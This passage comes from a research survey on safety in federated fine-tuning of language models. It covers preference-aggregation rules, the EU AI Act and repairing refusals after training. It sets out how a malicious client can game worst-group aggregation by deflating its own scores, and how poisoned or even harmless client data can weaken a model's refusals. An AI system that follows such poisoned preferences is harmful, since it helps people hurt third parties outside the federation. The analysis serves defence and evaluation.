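Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and training at one client doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The client's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. For a client with the opposite preference, the same change raises the loss to 0.84. The average of the two is 0.70, slightly worse than before training. If two clients of equal size disagree about every pair, leaving the model unchanged gives the lowest average loss.

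In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in reward models. They simulated 40 clients in four equal groups that preferred elementary or PhD-level answers, with or without humour. The averaged model picked a client's preferred answer 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It was right about 20 per cent of the time in one group and about 80 per cent in another.

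Each client then trained its copy on its own comparisons for ten steps, and accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent. The shared training had evidently taught the model to tell the styles apart, so each client only had to teach it which style to prefer. This approach worked less well when two groups had 15 clients each and the other two had five each, because the larger groups then had more influence on the average.

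OpenFedLLM's value alignment combines preferences by averaging models that clients have trained with DPO. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, instead had clients train a *selector*, a model that picks the better of two answers. The server averages the selectors, uses the result to judge pairs of the chatbot's answers, and tunes the chatbot on those judgements. On a summarisation task, a judge model rated the original Gemma-2B's summaries above human-written ones 67 per cent of the time. Averaging DPO-trained models lowered this to 49 per cent, while tuning with the best selector raised it to 87 per cent.

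Their second method, FedBiscuit, groups clients with similar preferences, trains a selector for each group and takes a majority vote of the selectors' choices. It forces the groups to be nearly equal in size, so with three selectors, a minority of one client in ten can't have a selector of its own. A minority large enough to have its own selector is still outvoted whenever the other two selectors choose differently.

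### Three hospitals and two answers

Clients can also score the chatbot's answers and let the server combine the scores. Suppose three hospitals score two answers to a question about a terminal illness, from 0 for useless to 1 for ideal:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hospital 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 |

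If the server rewards the model for a high average score, the model learns to give answer A, which suits the third hospital's patients badly. If the server counts only the lowest score, the model learns to give answer B, which raises the third hospital's score by 0.2 and lowers each of the others by 0.4.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a compromise in which a group's weight depends on how well the model has served it so far. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past scores and gives the group the weight

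$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

It then combines the $N$ groups' scores $r_g$ for an answer into a single reward:

$$R = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right).$$

This behaves much like a weighted average. Suppose the first two hospitals have running averages of 0.8. If the third has 0.75, its weight is 0.45 and the others have 0.27 each, so answer A still wins, by 0.20 to 0.15. If the third has 0.5, its weight rises to 0.91 and answer B wins, by 0.15 to 0.09. The third hospital's preferred answer therefore wins only when its running average is well below the others'. When all groups' scores are nearly equal, the server goes back to plain averaging.

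### Experiments with opinion surveys

Asking people to score every answer during training would be slow. In *PluralLLM* (March 2025), the same three researchers instead built a small model that uses some of a group's survey answers to predict what share of the group would choose each option in a new question. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The researchers trained the predictor with FedAvg across 60 per cent of the groups and tested it on the rest.

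The federated predictor scored about 4 per cent better than one trained centrally and was about equally fair to different groups. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46 per cent faster, after 634 rounds compared with 1,180 passes in central training. This did not save computation, because each round included six local passes. By their description, each group had made about 3,800 passes by round 634, over three times as many as in central training.

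In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025), they used these predictors to train a chatbot, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it. The model answered questions from the same surveys, either estimating what share of people would choose each option or ranking the options by popularity. Each country's predictor scored the answers, and the server combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using an early version of the adaptive rule. The server then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

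Many of the differences between rules were tiny, but one of the larger ones was in the ranking task, which was scored by how many options the model put in the right place, with more credit for places near the top. The adaptive rule had the best average across countries, at 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging and 0.53 for the lowest-score rule. The worst-served country, however, scored highest under plain averaging, at 0.47, compared with 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.44 under the lowest-score rule, which was meant to protect it. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule gave the worst-served group the highest score, 0.61, but in their results table 0.61 is the average over all groups.

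The APPA experiments added Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-0.6B and a second survey, OpinionQA, which divides Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party. These are the worst-served group's scores in the ranking task:

| Survey | Model | Original model | Average | Lowest score | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
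| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues claim in their abstract that APPA improves the worst-served group's alignment by up to 28 per cent over averaging. That figure is for Gemma on the country survey, where the worst-served country scored 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. The original model scored 0.434, so APPA's gain over it is only 6 per cent. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from a preliminary stage of training on the most common answer across all groups, which cut the score to 0.329. Averaging recovered a little of that loss, and APPA recovered all of it and slightly more.

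On the US survey, the gains over averaging were 2 to 10 per cent, and for two of the three models the lowest-score rule served the worst-off group better than APPA did. On the share-estimation task, the gains for Gemma and Llama were 2 to 4 per cent.

Protecting the worst-served group can lower the average score. In Llama's ranking results on the country survey, the lowest-score rule raised the worst-served country's score from 0.417 under averaging to 0.431, but lowered the average over all countries from 0.526 to 0.451. APPA raised both compared with averaging, to 0.487 and 0.536.

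Oddly, APPA had a better average in five of the six ranking comparisons than the rule that directly aims for a high average. The averaging runs may have stopped well short of their best possible result, or chance may have played a part. Srewa and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

The scores also measure agreement with PluralLLM's predictions, which are both the training reward and the test standard. If the predictor misjudges a country, the chatbot can get a high score there without matching what people think. The chatbot also gives every country the same answer because its input doesn't include which country is asking. Where countries really disagree, even the fairest rule can only affect how far that answer is from each country's preferences.

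### Whether this is safety research

A typical question in these surveys is whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. Matching people's opinions on this is a matter of fairness, and neither PluralLLM nor the two studies that build on it test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Wu, Liu and colleagues used 44,600 prompts from a safety dataset, but only for preference tuning. They then tested how often a judge preferred the chatbot's answers to GPT-4's.

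The work still matters for safety, because a preference for harmless answers can be one of the preferences that the server combines. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) include it in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, where half of the simulated clients held only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. Their method summarizes each client's preferences in a short list of numbers, and the chatbot's answers depend on whose list it receives.

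In Koo and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B and ten clients, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline 73 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 96 per cent for harmlessness. Averaging DPO-trained models instead gave 52 and 83 per cent, respectively. They don't separately report how the model answers harmful requests when it follows a client that taught it only about helpfulness, the case a safety tester would most want to see.

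Koo and colleagues also varied the share of clients that held harmlessness data, using a small Qwen model. When FedBiscuit combined the preferences, the model won 70 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons if two clients in ten held such data and 78 per cent if eight did, so its safety depended partly on how many clients had the data. With Koo and colleagues' own method, the figures were 87 and 90 per cent.

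Rules that protect the worst-served group can be riskier than majority voting. Suppose a user asks for help with threatening a neighbour. Two hospitals score a refusal 0.9 and a helpful answer 0.1, while a third, malicious hospital scores the refusal 0 and the helpful answer 1. The refusal wins by 0.6 to 0.4 under averaging, but the helpful answer wins by 0.1 to 0 under the lowest-score rule. The helpful answer also wins under APPA's formula if the malicious hospital's running average is 0.5 and the others' are 0.8. A client can gain extra weight by giving low scores, which reduce its own running average. Neither the systematic evaluation nor APPA tests a group that does this.

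### Limits for everyone or for each group

One way to prevent this is to set some fixed limits for all clients and let the groups' preferences count only within them. The best reason for this is that many of the people a chatbot could harm don't belong to the federation. The neighbour in the example has no client and no score, so no rule for combining the members' preferences can account for the neighbour's interests, however fair it is to the members. Also, if one group relaxes a limit in the shared model, it relaxes that limit for everyone else who uses the model.

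One argument for letting each group set its own limits is that it is unclear who should write the common ones. The judgments of Meta's filter and SQuARe's Korean annotators differed widely on what counts as harmful, and neither was simply mistaken. If the largest members or the server's operator set the limits, the minority that lost out under averaging may lose out again, with no score to show it. Groups also have different needs. For example, a pharmacist should get answers about lethal doses that a chatbot for teenagers probably shouldn't volunteer.

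Groups could set their own limits by keeping part of the model private. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) have each client add its own LoRA matrices to a shared model without ever sending them to the server. They tested this on DistilGPT-2, a very small model, with five clients that held 120 comparisons each. After 80 rounds, each client's model agreed with about 75 to 85 per cent of the client's own training comparisons, which is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. As with other personalised models, the server can't test the clients' final models.

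Researchers have said little about which preferences a shared model should not follow. Srewa and colleagues write in PluralLLM that balancing diverse values with ethical constraints "remains largely unaddressed". Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce users' harmful biases, and they call for guardrails without saying who should set them.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the limits depend on who bears the harm. Help with seriously hurting other people is a good candidate for a fixed limit, because the harm falls on people outside the group that wants the help. Each group can make its own choices about tone, religious guidance and the treatment of political questions. It is harder to set limits on information that could endanger the users themselves, such as drug doses. A federation could let any group be stricter than the shared model, but require a group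 that wants looser limits to show that its users need them, as a hospital pharmacy easily could.

The server could enforce a fixed limit by using a safety classifier to reject harmful answers before combining any scores. In the neighbour example, only the refusal would remain, so the malicious hospital's weight wouldn't matter. None of these experiments includes such a step. Anyone who adds one should check how often it rejects acceptable answers to each group's questions, since a classifier that makes more errors on one group's religion or dialect would make the system unfair to that group again.

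## Why safety came after privacy and performance

Researchers who call the safety of FedLLM neglected seldom explain why. The table lists seven possible causes and the evidence one would expect to find for each. Most of these causes are inferences from how the field developed.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| The field began with privacy and communication costs, and rewards work on them | Papers advertise savings and data protection, even when their subject is something else | Tao and colleagues describe the priorities, but not as a cause |
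| Shared benchmarks left safety out | Safety work grows once a common framework includes safety tests | Inferred |
| Researchers assumed that the base model would supply safety | Early studies start from models that refuse and don't test them again | Inferred |
| Defences against malicious clients seemed to cover safety | Authors describe harmful data as a problem that others are already solving | Tao and colleagues blame the defences' poor fit |
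| Hidden data makes safety hard to study | Topics that need no client data get more attention | Oh and Bui, about benchmarks |
| Few FedLLM systems are in use | Authors write about possible harms, not incidents | Inferred |
| Safety researchers work on centrally trained models | Federated safety papers borrow their methods after a delay | Inferred |

### Privacy was the reason, efficiency the measure of success

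McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning in a paper whose title begins with "Communication-Efficient". *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (2020) presents the method as a way to avoid storing personal data in one place. Language models made communication much harder because of their size. Wu and colleagues calculate that models in Meta's LLaMA family have 10 to 118 times as many parameters as BERT, a language model from 2018. Each training round also lasts until its slowest client finishes, so one phone on a poor connection delays everyone. Researchers already working on federated learning therefore had many privacy and communication problems to work on before they turned to harmful answers.

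Even papers on safety emphasise computational efficiency. Noh and Baek list a 96 per cent cut in computing time as one of their three main contributions, and Tao and colleagues say in their abstract that their defence barely slows training. Authors tend to use abstracts and lists of contributions to highlight what they expect reviewers to care about.

In *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues (2024) state their values more directly. They want AI systems to be robust, unbiased, energy efficient, transparent, ethical and secure. Preventing harmful answers could come under "ethical", but none of their five research priorities addresses it.

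There is less evidence that the field rewards such work at the expense of safety. Leading conferences accepted both Ye and colleagues' attack and Tao and colleagues' defence. Only a small share of early papers dealt with privacy, which suggests that researchers judged their work mainly by efficiency and accuracy. A proper test would compare how often conferences accept safety and efficiency papers of similar quality.

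Benchmarks probably helped keep these priorities in place. Later groups adopted safety tests once OpenFedLLM included them, as one would expect if a lack of tests had been holding people back. But benchmark designers choose tests for what they already think is important, so a missing test is partly a result of neglect.

Noh and Baek also overstate the gap. They say five earlier studies "largely overlooked" responsible AI, but they took their own safety tests from one of those studies, OpenFedLLM.

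### What researchers took for granted

Noh and Baek's experiment showed that it is wrong to assume a model's developer has taken care of safety just because the model already refuses nearly all harmful requests. A researcher who starts from such a model could easily make this assumption.

Early FedLLM researchers had less reason to make this assumption. Noh and Baek name Vicuna and Alpaca as typical starting models in earlier work. Academic groups built both by instruction-tuning the first LLaMA. Meta had not trained that model to refuse, so any refusals from Vicuna or Alpaca came from the tuning data.

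More likely, researchers assumed that somebody else would deal with refusals before anyone used the model. The evidence for this is mostly that their papers report no refusal tests, which would also be true if they had never thought about the question. The assumption became hard to defend in 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

There is better evidence that some people thought existing research on attacks already had the problem under control. In February 2024, Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues wrote that researchers were combating data poisoning through comprehensive benchmarking, and cited FedSecurity under its earlier title. They added that security remained a key task. Four months later, Ye and colleagues showed that the standard robust aggregation rules did little to keep a chatbot refusing harmful requests.

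Tao and colleagues say that the lack of systematic work on security is "partly due to" a mismatch between older defences and LoRA updates. They argue that the assumptions behind those defences fail in FedLLM.

The mismatch better explains why the older defences failed than why few people studied the problem. A failed defence gives researchers a good reason to propose a new one, so the mismatch could have delayed research only while people wrongly believed the old defences would carry over. It also doesn't explain the lack of work on harmful text from honest clients.

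### Hidden data hinders operators more than researchers

*Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) describes a natural trade-off between privacy and auditing the data. If this trade-off had held back safety research, we would expect it to have also held back research on any other topic that requires inspecting clients' data.

Privacy research also needs data that is normally hidden, so researchers use public substitutes. Guo, Liu and colleagues needed private emails to measure leakage, so they used the public Enron collection. Safety researchers similarly use public conversations and public sets of harmful requests. In a simulation, the researcher controls every client and can read all the data, so hidden data can't explain why privacy came before safety.

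Because the data in real federations is hidden, Noh and Baek had to choose how much of their data would be harmful, as did *FedDetox*. Without knowing the true share, researchers can't say whether unintended poisoning is common or rare.

Federations could measure this without exposing any participant. Suppose 20 hospitals each run the same filter over 1,000 examples and send the number flagged through secure aggregation. A total of 1,200 would mean that the filter flagged 6 per cent of the data, but it would not reveal which hospitals held the flagged examples. The filter's errors would affect the result, so each hospital would also need to check a small sample by hand.

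Something similar already exists for fairness. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) presents CryptoFair-FL, a system that uses cryptography to check for bias without collecting the data in one place. The paper claims that the system can handle about 100 institutions on current hardware and allows the bias examination that the EU AI Act requires. Regulators don't have to accept that claim, and a bias check wouldn't find harmful answers, but the system does show that an audit can be done even when the data is hidden.

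### Few chatbots in use, and little demand for safe ones

Phone keyboards are the best-known use of federated learning. A keyboard model suggests the next word, and people don't use it to get instructions for making a weapon. In industry, the infrastructure studies that Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues cite include forecasts of traffic flow, water consumption and energy demand. A guide on the website of the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, gives healthcare, speech and autonomous transport as examples. Some of these systems could hurt people by making mistakes, but a traffic forecasting model doesn't take requests, so users can't ask it for harmful help.

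Federated chatbots seem to be much rarer. Wu and colleagues write that communication overhead, differences between clients' data, and limited memory and computing power "significantly limit" the use of FedLLM in practice. In 2024, Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues still hoped that regulation would push federated learning as a whole "toward mainstream adoption". Their experiment used a BERT model with 110 million parameters to sort emails into 20 categories, as a stand-in for software that screens job applications. Such a classifier can treat applicants unfairly, but it doesn't generate text.

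Few users would mean few incidents to prompt research. This fits how authors argue for their work. Noh and Baek, for example, title their section on the danger "Potential Risk in FedLLM" and illustrate it with an imagined question about shares. But a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that deployed models are safe, because members may not report incidents.

Privacy and efficiency were urgent before anyone had a chatbot to release, so a lack of users did less to hold back research on them than research on safety. A federation can't train a large model at all until its clients can run and send it with the computing power and bandwidth they have. And the GDPR has applied since 2018, with fines that had come close to €4.5 billion by January 2024, by Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues' count. A hospital risked a fine under an established law if it pooled patients' records without permission,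 but faced no comparable threat over the harmful answers a future chatbot might give.

Legal writing also focused mainly on privacy. *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* notes a "dearth" of work by lawyers on federated learning, then analyses the method under data protection law. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks and policies, is a partial exception. It says that generative AI requires more regulation of a system's outputs as well as its input data.

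Safety researchers were best placed to raise the question of safety in federated training earlier, but most of them were working on centrally trained models. That made sense, since those models have far more users. The broad survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) mentions that federated learning needs ethical and legal oversight but presents it mainly as a solution to privacy problems.

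Safety methods also came to FedLLM late and from outside the field. Noh and Baek, writing in February 2025, believe they were the first to bring constitutional AI (from 2022) and safety filtering with Llama Guard (from 2023) into FedLLM. AdvBench and MD-Judge also came from outside. The delay of one to three years is consistent with two groups of researchers who rarely worked together. Federated researchers didn't need to invent new safety methods, and could have borrowed these tools sooner if someone had asked for them.

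### What the EU AI Act requires of a federation

A law that held someone responsible for harmful output could create the missing demand for safety. The EU AI Act does this only partly, because its duties depend on whether the federation has produced a new *general-purpose model* (one that can do many tasks) or a *high-risk system* (one for a sensitive use such as medicine).

For general-purpose models, most duties fall on the *provider*, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, if several organisations develop a model together, the provider is typically the group's coordinator but may be the group itself.

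But members who fine-tune an existing model will rarely count as providers of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If members can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the fallback threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, according to Freshfields.

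Noh and Baek's federation gives an idea of the distance. It ran for 50 rounds, with five clients per round, 25 steps per client and 16 examples per step, which makes 100,000 examples. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, the total is

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^8 = 4.8 \times 10^{18}$$

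operations, about 7,000 times below the fallback threshold.

If a federation crossed the threshold, its members would have to document only their own changes and the new training data. The stricter duties to look for serious risks and carry out adversarial testing apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give the final interpretation of the Act.

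The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much safety a model loses, since LoRA training on harmless data can weaken refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used in pre-training. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) therefore proposes a test that combines computation with a check for new or greater risks. It also argues that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under product liability law, and so may be liable for defects. By that standard, a federated run that removed a model's refusals could have legal consequences even if it used little computation.

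The rules for high-risk systems have no such threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues expected most applications suited to federated learning, including medical ones, to count as high-risk. The January 2024 draft they studied set a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

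The provider of such a system must examine the training data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, keep the system accurate and robust, and manage its quality. These duties could lead a hospital group to find dangerous medical advice, but they don't specifically require it to test refusals. They also don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

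Another difficulty for federations, according to Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, is that the AI Act has no "joint providership", whereas data protection law allows several organisations to be responsible together. The researchers conclude that the server's operator should count as the only provider, although it can't see the data it is responsible for. They suggest contracts that require clients to report on their data, supported by cryptographic checks.

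If the operator uses these contracts to set far-reaching rules for how clients handle data, it may become the *controller* under the GDPR, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The hospitals would then be processors acting on its behalf. An operator that made every hospital filter out harmful text to make the model safer could therefore take on more responsibility for patients' privacy.

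Hospitals can negotiate a fair division of these duties because they have large datasets, take part in many rounds and already follow strict record-keeping rules. Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues see almost no scope for such negotiation in a federation of phones, where the operator has to take all the responsibility. They recommend strict terms of service and software that is isolated as much as possible from the rest of the phone.

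Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues drew five research priorities from the Act: data quality, energy use, what privacy means under the Act, privacy techniques that satisfy it, and a common compliance framework. In their experiment, federated training used five times as much energy as centralised training to reach 50 per cent accuracy. A later position paper from 2025, which AI World summarises, again presents federated learning as a way to meet the Act's data requirements. So far the Act seems to have given researchers new reasons to work on privacy and efficiency, but to have had less effect on whether they test for harmful answers.

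### Whether the server can fix everything at the end

In Ye and colleagues' work, the server restored an attacked model's refusals without any client data. If every federation can do this after its last training round, the delay in studying safety arguably matters little, and researchers were right to solve privacy and efficiency first. This argument holds only if the server is allowed and able to retrain the model, nobody uses earlier versions, and nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards.

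The members' agreement determines whether the server may retrain the model. Some members may object to safety training because it can make the model less accurate at other tasks, as Li, Ngai and colleagues found. But if the operator is the only provider and the members forbid retraining, the operator is responsible for a model it can't fix.

Whether the server can retrain the model depends partly on the encryption. Secure aggregation gives the server a combined model that it can read and train further, but homomorphic encryption does not. Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues point out that under homomorphic encryption the server can't evaluate the model either, so the clients have to test it. This works only if the clients are trustworthy and have suitable test data, and the provider remains liable for the result. Someone with the decryption key could repair the model, but the federation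 has to choose that person in advance. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner.

The computation required is moderate. Noh and Baek's constitutional AI took 160 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, slightly longer than the 140 minutes the federated training itself took. A company that coordinates several hospitals can afford this, but a volunteer project might have to rent the machines.

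That figure also shows why Noh and Baek's result is weak evidence for repairing safety only at the end of training. Their server ran 50 steps of safety training in each of the 50 rounds. Only experiments such as those by Ye and colleagues and by Li, Ngai and colleagues test repair after the damage has built up.

Clients have good reason to use an early version. If version 30 already answers medical questions well, a hospital may not want to wait for version 100. Some federations will never produce a final version, because they keep training as new records come in. The danger is mainly to honest users. Someone who wants a chatbot without refusals gains little by saving version 30, because they can train a private copy on harmful data at any time.

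On phones, locked-down software could keep users from chatting with a version of the model that the server hasn't released. Hospitals that run the model themselves would need a contract that prohibits such use. Calling a version unfinished may not help them legally, because the European Commission counts internal use of a general-purpose model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for a service to others or affects people's rights.

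Testing only the final model may also break the law. Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues doubt that it would satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, which call for systematic checks during development. Their concern was accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. Frequent checks can waste energy, however, since clients sitting idle during validation used 31 per cent of the energy in their experiment. They suggest checking every few rounds, or testing one version while clients train the next. Either approach would suit a test like AdvBench, which the server can run on its own.

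The assumption that nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards is the hardest to defend. Many federations exist so that each member can adapt the shared model to its own patients or customers, and this fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even if the data are harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes its copy will almost certainly stay below the Act's threshold for modified general-purpose models, so those rules won't require it to test that copy.

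Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test a model in general use and that whoever modifies it test it again in the setting where people will rely on it. They also recommend keeping the original version for comparison. A federation could extend this by giving the same harmful request to the pre-trained model, the shared model and the hospital's own copy. If only the hospital's copy complies, local training is the likely cause. If the shared model also complies but the pre-trained one refuses, the fault probably arose in the federation.

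The operator could also help clients preserve the repair by sending a small set of safety examples with every release and asking clients to finish their own training with it. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only a few such examples to restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning. The method depends on clients' cooperation, but honest clients have little reason to refuse such a short step.

Even a lasting repair may fix only refusals and leave the model less truthful than before. If the model already refuses harmless questions from some groups, extra refusal training might make that worse.

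In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the repair's success depended heavily on the choice of safety examples, so an operator would have to test the repaired model to know whether it was safe to release.
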